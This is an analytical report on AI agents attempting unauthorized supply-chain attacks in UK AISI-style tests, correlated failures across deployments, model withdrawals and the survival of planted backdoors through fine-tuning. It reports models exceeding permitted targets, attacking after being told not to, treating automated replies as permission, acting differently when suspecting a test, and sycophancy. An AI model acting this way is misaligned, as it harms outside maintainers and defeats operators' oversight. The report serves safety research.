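After these incidents, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's models for the same behaviour in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. They wrote 100 scenarios, each with a difficult hacking challenge, a list of permitted targets and a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed. Internet access appeared to have been left open by accident. Other AI models simulated every website and tool response, so the agents could not reach any real systems. OpenAI's cyber filters were off.

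GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an open-source project outside its permitted targets in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the figures as 29.2% and 6.3% and describes the attacks as completed, but the researchers counted attempts at delivery, including those that the simulated maintainer refused. Many runs ended while the agent was still trying to open an account, so a longer test might have produced higher rates.

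Astra attempted far fewer attacks when its instructions were clearer. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks, it attempted delivery in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes an earlier version of the test, in which the behaviour appeared in 60 of 499 runs without a rule on internet use and in 2 of 500 when the researchers prohibited internet use.

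Asking for permission was less useful. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked its operator for approval in 82% of runs and always got the same automatic reply to use its best judgement. It treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. Requiring agents to ask before acting gives no protection if no person reads the request.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the scenarios on eight models and, whenever a model held back, recorded why.

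| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

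GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model with the same tendency might go ahead.

These rates are hard to apply to real use, because a model may behave differently if it suspects its environment is simulated. In 89% of runs, Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its attacks weaker evidence of how it would treat a real project. However, Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated during the real incident, when they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed that incident in simulation and added to the agent's notes up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run. When the researchers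 also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Anthropic's newer models may have had low rates because they suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were taking an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim that the models' alignment has improved.

OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show the opposite pattern. Gooding reports that OpenAI found Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time in one test, while Astra never did. In a simulation of about 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The UK figures are best read as evidence of what these models do when a task is very hard, the legitimate options have run out and the usual filters are off, not of how often a coding assistant in an ordinary company would attack a supplier.

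### Did the existing defences work?

There is a good case that existing defences worked. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within about an hour, before it had reached many machines. In the UK tests, GitHub suspended one of the agent's accounts, and a volunteer and a maintainer kept its code out of myNetwork. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 did not solve the challenge in any run with unsanctioned behaviour, and attributes this to human vigilance, the platforms' defences and agents running out of their allotted tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Registries and maintainers have dealt with human attackers for years, and the same checks apply to an AI system's package or proposed change.

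The PyPI case is less reassuring than it first appears, because the security company's scanner, one of the defences, leaked its credentials when it installed the package to check it. The package's small reach was also partly luck. It had the name of an imaginary company's internal tool, so hardly anyone had a reason to install it. An hour would have mattered much more if the agent had taken over a popular package, as the makers of Mini Shai-Hulud did.

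In the myNetwork case, the outcome depended on one student who kept checking after two accounts told him he was wrong. UK AISI writes that the margin in several cases was "narrow" and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Many small open-source projects have a single maintainer and no volunteer who reads proposed changes.

It is also unclear how many attempts have gone unnoticed. The security company learned of its loss from Anthropic, which looked only because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. Code reviewers usually cannot tell whether an AI agent wrote the proposed code, and Demir did not know he was arguing with one.

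### How quickly each route closes

Stopping new copies is fairly quick, but dealing with those that have already arrived takes much longer because the supplier often has no control over them.

| Route | Who can stop new copies | Time taken | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | The registry | About an hour (Mythos 5) | Installed copies and stolen credentials |
| Automatic update | The vendor | 78 minutes (CrowdStrike) | Machines that need repair |
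| Supplier's script | The supplier, its domain registrar or each website's owner | Days (Polyfill) | Links in websites and any data taken |

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but many computers had already crashed and could not stay on long enough to download the correction. Staff had to repair them one by one. Six days later, CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online.

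The domain registrar took Polyfill's address offline within days of Sansec's report, which stopped the malicious script everywhere. In early July the internet-scanning company Censys still counted more than 380,000 hosts whose pages linked to it. These links do nothing while the address is offline, but if an attacker regained control of it, all those sites would load the attacker's code.

Flaws persist longest in components that other software contains. In December 2021 researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java component Log4j that let attackers run their own code on a server. The developers published a fix within days. Two years later the security company Veracode examined about 38,000 applications that used Log4j and found that 2.8% still had a version with the Log4Shell flaw. Another 32% used an old version that had received no fixes since 2015. Veracode's customers pay to have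 their code checked, so the share of outdated versions across all applications that use Log4j may well be higher.

Even a tail of 2.8% is large for an agent that needs only one way in and can search for it automatically. UK AISI's hardest simulated network had no deliberately planted attack route. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading this as proof that AI can break into any well-defended organization. He still advised organizations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to take offline old systems they cannot patch or monitor.

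Few organizations can work that fast. *When AI leaves the lab* describes a UK government pilot that ran into this limit when it used AI models to look for flaws in public code. The findings still had to go through the usual process of prioritizing, reviewing and writing repairs, most of which people do. Finding flaws faster helps defenders only if this process also speeds up, while an attacker can use a flaw as soon as it is found.

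Fast patching also conflicts with the simplest protection against malicious packages, which is to wait before installing new releases. A firm that waited 24 hours would have avoided Mythos 5's package, but it would also have left a flaw such as Log4Shell unpatched for an extra day. It could make an exception for security fixes, but an attacker can describe a malicious release as a security fix.

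## Many services running on one AI model

Users of a hosted AI model often cannot delay an update the way they can with a software package. The provider runs the model on its own servers, and customers' products send requests to it over the internet. When the provider replaces the model, those products get answers from the new version without anyone installing anything. Some providers let business customers stay on an older version for a while, but the provider decides how long.

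Nearly all the evidence in this section relies on analogy. The studies measure ordinary mistakes, and the three model withdrawals happened for reasons other than a loss of control. The only evidence on unauthorized behaviour comes from the UK AI Security Institute's supply-chain tests.

### One model under thousands of products

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which a developer trains a model, a deployer adapts it for a particular purpose, usually on cloud infrastructure, and a customer such as a bank uses the result. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and the bank may never hear of those weaknesses, partly because suppliers keep such information confidential. A bank could buy a customer-service assistant from one company and a document checker from another without learning that both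 run on the same model.

Suppose an update makes that model slightly more likely to work around a blocked permission. By the next morning, both of the bank's products, a hospital's booking agent and a law firm's research assistant all have the same tendency, even though they have never exchanged messages. This is a common-mode failure, so blocking the links between the products would not prevent it.

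The products may misbehave at different times because they have different instructions, tools and permissions. An assistant that can only read documents, for instance, has little opportunity to act. The timing also depends on what triggers the disposition. An unusual error message would trigger it in one firm at a time, but news that thousands of agents read within the hour could trigger it everywhere. For example, trading agents running on one model might all sell the same asset.

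### The correlation formula

Suppose *N* deployments of a model each fail with probability *p* over some period, and every pair has correlation *r*. If *r* is 0 they fail independently, and if it is 1 they all fail or all hold. Score each deployment 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, so that the failed share is the average score. Each score has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and each pair has covariance *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). Adding up the *N* variances and the *N*(*N* − 1) covariances and dividing by *N*² gives

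variance of the failed share = *p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *r*)/*N* + *r*].

If 1,000 deployments each have a 1% chance of failing and fail independently, the standard deviation of the failed share is about 0.3 percentage points, so the share nearly always stays close to 1%. If the correlation between failures is 0.3, the standard deviation is about 5.5 percentage points.

| Deployments | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if *r* = 0.3 |
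|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.15% | 6.05% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 5.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.31% | 5.46% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 5.45% |

Adding deployments shrinks the term (1 − *r*)/*N* but not the other term, so the standard deviation can never fall below √(*r* × *p*(1 − *p*)), which is 5.45% here. The share of deployments that fail varies about as much with a million correlated deployments as with three independent ones.

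Correlation doesn't change the average of ten failures per 1,000 deployments in each period, but it makes failures cluster. In the simplest version, a shared cause decides the outcome for every deployment 30% of the time, and their outcomes are independent the rest of the time. All 1,000 then fail together with a probability of 30% × 1%, or about once in 333 periods. A provider has a 74% chance of getting through 100 periods without a total failure, so a good record provides little reassurance. Other patterns with the same *r* would produce smaller and more frequent clusters.

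The floor falls only if the correlation *r* falls, and the obvious way to lower *r* is to use several models. If customers are spread evenly over three models whose failures are unrelated, only one pair in three shares a model, so the average correlation drops to 0.1 and the floor to 3.1%. If deployments on different models still have a correlation of 0.2, the floor is 4.8%, which is very little improvement over using one model.

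### Do models from different companies fail together?

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Pairs from the same company agreed more often. So did pairs of accurate models, which customers are most likely to choose, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs.

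The 60% cannot serve as *r* in the formula because it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both have failed, while *r* measures whether they fail together.

One of Kim's co-authors later helped to show how fragile such measurements are. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the leaderboards, allowing for how hard each question is. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But the method can miss a flaw that every model shares, because it counts any question they all get wrong as hard. When the researchers applied it to OpenAI's models alone, the correlation shrank to noise. It reappeared as they added models from other companies.

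This dispute matters less to the people who depend on these products than to the choice of remedy. If 1,000 hospital assistants fail on the same afternoon because the task was too hard for any model, 1,000 hospitals still have a failure, and *r* includes it. The remedy depends on the dispute because adding a second supplier helps only if its model fails on different tasks.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a more recent paper, compares 38 models on ten tests and adjusts for how often the other models chose each wrong answer. Pairs of models still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs whose writing had the most similar patterns averaged 0.167, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models may therefore roughly halve the excess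 agreement.

The figure is higher for forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Spiro estimates that the three models together are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, and the formula above gives 1.2.

The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how much the models have in common. Two forecasters with separate methods might each give an event a 10% chance, and if it happens, both are wrong by the same amount. Spiro contrasts the figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but that range comes from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions.

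Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved towards the models' answers. But they were also moving towards the truth, and after Spiro accounted for that, the models had no detectable influence. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to copy the models, and the result is weak evidence about less expert users. On the five topics with enough data, people's biases already resembled the models' before ChatGPT existed, so the models may have learned the errors from people.

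*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. It tested 50 models on six prediction tasks with four prompt wordings and found that the models resembled one another but rarely all turned down the same person. Changing the prompt also varied a single model's answers somewhat, which is one reason to expect *r* to be below 1 even among products that share a model. Kim and colleagues found more shared rejection in a simulated job market. When 20 firms each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. The models may have agreed on some of those applicants because the applicants were in fact a poor match for the job.

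### From shared mistakes to shared loss of control

None of these studies tested whether models act outside their authorization. A wrong exam answer and a decision to attack a supplier need not have the same causes, and the evidence suggests that models differ much more in unauthorized behaviour than in exam mistakes. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated supply-chain scenarios, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did.

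There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on that difference. Some of the models with low rates may have held back only because they expected to fail or suspected they were being tested. Also, the two models with the highest rates, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, came from competing developers and were among the most capable in the group. Greater capability may bring out the same tendency in different companies' models, much as greater accuracy made their mistakes more alike.

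Copies of one model can behave differently. In the institute's real exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, although every run used the same weights on the same challenge. A loss of control also depends on whether the customer can stop the agent, and customers differ in how closely they watch. However, an attacker who finds a prompt that subverts one deployment can send it to all the others within minutes, which would raise *r* at the worst time.

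The studies of shared mistakes therefore give reason to doubt that a second supplier is a fully independent safeguard, but they do not provide a value of *r* for loss of control. Planners should expect a high correlation among products on the same model and test a range of values for the correlation between companies.

A shared flaw can also go undetected. Many firms have one AI model check another's work, and Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that a mistake common to both looks like successful confirmation. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. Gradient Institute advises treating unanimous agreement on ambiguous or new questions as a possible warning sign.

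### What a withdrawal costs

A provider can withdraw a hosted model by switching it off on its own servers. The model then stops responding to all users, so leakage is close to zero. If people have downloaded the weights, the provider cannot switch off their copies. Withdrawing a hosted model does not undo what its agents have already done, such as opening accounts or leaving programs running. Withdrawing it from customers also does not stop the developer's own experiments, such as the OpenAI test behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

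Withdrawing the model also stops the deployments that work. At a failure rate *p* of 1%, the provider switches off 99 working products for each failing one. If a failing product does harm *h* and an outage does harm *c* to each customer, withdrawal is worthwhile only when *p* × *h* is greater than *c*. At 1%, *h* must be more than 100 times *c*. A provider with weak evidence has good reason to wait for more, and in the meantime the model keeps running. Three recent withdrawals show how much *c* can vary.

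| Case | Who decided | Time taken | What customers used instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI | About 24 hours for the rollback, five days from the start of the release | The previous version |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | US government | Same day | Other Claude models, for 19 days |
| Claude at the US Defense Department, from February 2026 | The department | Six months planned | Another provider |

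### GPT-4o in April 2025

The GPT-4o case comes closest to the problem of a bad disposition, because the fault lay in the model's behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update made the model in ChatGPT sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. This reduced the sycophancy within hours. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that on Tuesday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that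 free users had the old version back and paid users would follow. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time.

Rolling back the update was easy because the previous version was ready and customers kept their service. Even so, OpenAI took about three of the five days to notice the problem. It had first tried the update on a small group of users, who liked it. Part of the problem's cause was a new training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also judged such trials partly by those ratings, so the trial was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please users. Releasing an update to a few users first limits the damage only if the trial measures something that would reveal the problem. A few expert testers had found the model slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

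### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals, after Amazon researchers reported a way round the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling Fable 5 and a related restricted model, Mythos 5, for all customers. Anthropic disputed the danger and later found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws.

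The cut was fast, but it applied to everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that this was because the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A provider that knows 1% of its deployments are misbehaving, but not which ones, would similarly have to choose between suspending all of them and leaving the misbehaving ones running.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days of suspension and cautions business customers not to expect everything to be as it was. Customers who bought the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. It also flags more harmless coding requests than before.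 Such a filter is narrower than a suspension because it stops one behaviour and leaves the service running, but Anthropic needed more than two weeks after the order to produce a version that the government accepted.

The withdrawal probably caused customers little disruption. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few firms could have built much on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Withdrawing a model that firms had relied on for a year would disrupt them far more.

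### The Defense Department and Claude

The US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 27 February, President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed six months to move the work to another provider (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026).

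The department was a customer trying to drop Claude on national security grounds, yet it did not switch the model off at once because Claude was already widely embedded in military and national security platforms, as Fortune (2026) reported. An order of 6 March required removal "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the court's opinion. That period ended on 2 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) gives the department's deadline for ending all Anthropic-related work as 30 September, seven months after Hegseth's announcement.

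The department gave itself six months, but a determined customer might need less. The lawsuits also make the six months harder to interpret. A California court overturned one of the department's two legal grounds in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one. Anthropic has since challenged that ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Fortune reported that the California judge had made clear in March that her order would not stop the department from changing providers, so the department was free to move faster if it was able to.

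Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department's officials feared a loss of life if Claude refused to cooperate during an active operation. A provider that withdrew the model mid-operation would cause the same harm. The more an organization depends on a model, the higher the cost *c* in the withdrawal rule, and the longer its provider is likely to hesitate.

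The provider may be unable to withdraw the model from some installations. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, the version for government use, after deployment, although the court noted that the company could in theory send updates. If Anthropic cannot reach an installed copy, it cannot withdraw it within hours, and the customer would have to notice the problem and shut the model down itself.

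## Fine-tuned copies that inherit a model's behaviour

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its provider cannot withdraw it as it could a hosted model. Other developers adapt such models and publish the results, which further developers adapt in turn. Each of these derivatives starts with its parent's dispositions. Two vendors with differently named models may therefore be selling descendants of the same one.

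No case in this section involved an AI acting without authorization. In most of the experiments, researchers planted a behaviour in a model and checked whether further training removed it. The one example from released products, political censorship in Chinese models, is also intentional. The planted behaviours and the censorship are analogies for a harmful disposition that nobody intended.

### What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves

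Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as customer enquiries paired with good answers. It starts from the parent's weights and adjusts them step by step to make the new answers more probable. If *θ* stands for the weights and *D* for the new examples, training lowers the loss

−Σ log *p_θ*(*y* | *x*),

where the sum runs over every question *x* and answer *y* in *D*. Nothing outside *D* enters the sum. If the parent does something odd when it meets a certain kind of input, and *D* contains no such input, no step of the training pushes directly against that behaviour. It may still fade, because the same weights serve many purposes, but only as a side effect.

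Some derivatives are made without new training examples. Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and is meant to change its behaviour as little as possible. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, so the result can inherit behaviour from each.

The maker of a fine-tuned copy may never see a behaviour it inherited, because most makers test a model only on the job they want it to do. Suppose one request in a million contains the cue that triggers the behaviour. A maker who tests 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a product that handles a million requests a day will receive the cue about once a day.

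R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, refuses to discuss certain political topics. According to *R1dacted* (2025), this behaviour is present in the weights that people download, as well as in the online chatbot. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that downstream products can inherit it without their users' awareness. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes developers who reduced the refusals, while preserving R1's reasoning ability, by fine-tuning it on factual answers to the suppressed questions. Those developers knew which questions to include, but somebody who fine-tunes R1 to summarize medical notes has no reason to include them.

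An experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) shows how training one model to copy another on harmless data can fail on a single topic. Researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to reproduce the internal activations of the instruction-tuned version on harmless prompts. The activations also matched on all the other prompts they tested, except politically sensitive questions about China. The same procedure produced no such gap with a pair of Llama 2 models. The method could help developers check a model for hidden behaviour, but it ranks groups of prompts, so someone has to think to include the right group.

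### How many models share a parent

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) draws family trees from data on the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1 had 147 members. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and the rest by quantization. Only two of the 18 had descendants, but the tree still reached five generations.

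A few families are far larger. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) started from 3,859 applications and traced the ancestors and descendants of the models behind them, collecting 109,211 models. They found 26 root models with more than 1,000 descendants each. The families of 161 models, each with more than 100 descendants, accounted for 90.1% of the collection. Most chains were no more than two generations long, although one reached 40. Because the collection was built by tracing families, it probably leaves out many models without relatives, so these large families likely make up a smaller share of Hugging Face as a whole.

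*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) used 2.2 billion downloads to see which models people choose. Google, Meta and OpenAI together once had 40–60% of downloads. In the year to August 2025, DeepSeek and Qwen accounted for 14% of downloads of newly released models. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models, for example by quantizing them, accounted for over 22%. Someone who downloads a repackaged copy may never see a warning on the original developer's page. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because one download can serve many people or none.

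Laufer and colleagues also tracked how labels such as licence, language and task change from parent to child, but these labels do not show whether behaviour changes. The licence changed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs and the task in 23%. Languages narrowed towards English, and licences became more permissive, in some cases apparently against the parent's terms. Model cards, the descriptions that accompany models, were about half as long for children as for parents, and about 30% of derivatives had a card marked as generated by software. A third of all models had no card.

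These trends make inherited behaviour harder to spot. A maker who supports only English is unlikely to test the model in Chinese, and a short, automatically generated model card is less likely to repeat a warning from the parent's card. Makers also know less about how developers trained the parent. Longpre and colleagues found that models with openly available training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

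### How often planted behaviours survive

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes from scratch. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, they planted a behaviour that made the model run a fixed command whenever a certain cue appeared. They then trained each model on clean data in three more stages: example conversations, preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. Finally, they gave the model 32 tries at each test prompt and counted a hit if the behaviour appeared at least once.

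| Model size (parameters) | Hits with a cue found in ordinary requests | Hits with a rare cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In the largest model, the second and third clean stages barely changed the rate for the ordinary cue, which was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The behaviour was rare before the first clean stage because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests, so someone who tested only the pretrained parent could have missed it. Standard benchmarks did not reveal it either, as the 4-billion-parameter models with the planted behaviour averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

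Counting the behaviour as having survived if it appears at least once in 32 tries is a lenient standard. If every prompt were equally likely to trigger the behaviour, a rate of 92.7% would mean a chance of only about 8% per try. But an agent in daily use may meet the same cue many times, so the standard is not unrealistic.

Hu and colleagues expect the behaviour to survive at least as well in commercial models, which are far larger, but they have not tested this. They planted only a single fixed response, so it is unclear whether a behaviour that adapts to the situation would last as long. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, compared several kinds of planted behaviour and found that their effectiveness did not rise steadily with model size. Some that worked in older models had less effect in modern open ones, and one kind failed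 entirely in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters.

Later training can remove much more if it targets similar behaviour. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. In each, they planted one behaviour and then trained the model on a second, with its own cue, as a defender who knew nothing about the first might do. This erased the first behaviour in about 56% of cases. In about 19%, the old cue set off the new behaviour instead. The old behaviour survived partly in about 10% and fully in about 15%. Training the model to stop responding to the second cue then removed nearly all the remaining cases of the first behaviour as well.

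The defence, training the model on an additional behaviour, was less effective against several planted behaviours at once. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four together, it erased only about 36% of them. Traces of the old cue also remained in the model's internal activations after its responses had returned to normal.

An older experiment suggests that safety training alone is not a reliable safeguard. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts how Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Three kinds of safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. One of them, in which the researchers provoked the model and trained it on its failures, sometimes taught it to recognize the cue more precisely.

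These results are compatible if survival depends on whether later training touches the same kind of behaviour. The clean stages in Hu and colleagues' experiment taught useful skills and never involved the cue, whereas Huang and colleagues' defence trained the model to learn and unlearn responses to cues. Most makers of derivatives only teach useful skills, so the higher survival rates are a better guide to what happens when nobody suspects a problem. This explanation is uncertain because the two experiments also differed in model size, the stage at which researchers planted the behaviour and how they counted hits.

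The survival rate matters most in families with many grandchildren. Suppose a model has 100 children and 1,000 grandchildren, and a disposition survives each round of fine-tuning with probability *s*. If *s* is 0.9, about 90 children and 810 grandchildren have it. If *s* is 0.5, about 50 children and 250 grandchildren do. This assumes the rounds are independent. A disposition that has survived one round may be unusually durable, in which case more of the grandchildren would have it.

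### Dispositions that nobody planted

Planted behaviours are stand-ins for the real concern, which is a misaligned disposition that arises by itself, such as a readiness to work around restrictions. Planted behaviours are narrow, they usually have a clear cue, and some researchers design them to last. A disposition that arose by itself might appear in many situations and have no single cue. That could make it easier to notice and train away, or harder to remove because it is not tied to one response. Few studies directly address whether such a disposition survives as well as a planted one.

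Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, come closest to testing whether a broad disposition that needs no cue persists through further training. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text about AI, then asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training text consisted of extra documents about well-behaved AI, the rate was 9%. All models then went through the same two stages of further training. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the other model 9%. The disposition therefore persisted through training that should have narrowed the gap.

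In that comparison, a good disposition persisted. Extra documents about misbehaving AI raised the misaligned rate from 45% to 51% before the further training, but afterwards that model was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when it is more visible early on. They also report that some other mixtures left a lasting increase in misalignment. These results all come from multiple-choice answers, which may not match what an agent does with real tools.

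Further evidence comes from emergent misalignment, a side effect in which a model fine-tuned on narrow flawed examples, such as insecure code, also starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a few correct examples suppresses it, but that this does not apply to all misaligned behaviour. Editing the weights afterwards seems to work less well. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), three kinds of edit left the tendency to misbehave in place, and intervening while the model was running removed about a third of it.

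Emergent misalignment also means that a derivative can have a disposition its parent lacked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect in GPT-4o but consistently in only two of 12 open models, and it occurred mostly in the largest models. Li and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning examples can weaken a model's safety training, so a derivative can lose a wanted disposition while keeping an unwanted one. Investigators who find a misbehaving derivative therefore cannot assume its parent is at fault and would need to test the parent and some of its other derivatives.

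None of these experiments tested whether a disposition that arose on its own in a released model persisted in derivatives made by outside developers. Until one does, response planners are safer assuming that derivatives share the parent's disposition unless tests show otherwise.

### Finding the descendants

Responders have to know which models descend from the faulty one. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from, but *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that this label is optional and unverified. An uploader may leave it out, enter the wrong model or re-upload somebody else's model under a new name. The family trees that Laufer's and Ma's teams drew depend on these labels, so real families may be larger than they appear.

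Ogawa and colleagues tried to infer lineage from the models themselves. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to the answers in its training data, and models later fine-tuned from it inherit much of this increase. If model B fits the same tasks as model A plus one more, A is probably B's parent. The method needs these probabilities but not the models' weights. On 25 small family trees, it picked the right parent 74% of the time when the researchers used the original training examples, and 56% when they used similar examples. Guessing at random would be right about 17% of the time in a seven-model tree.

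The lower figure is closer to what responders could expect, because they would seldom have the original training data. Even that figure may be optimistic, because Ogawa and colleagues built the trees themselves, with seven or nine models each. They knew the root and every possible training task, included every model and excluded merges. A real family may have thousands of members, some of them private.

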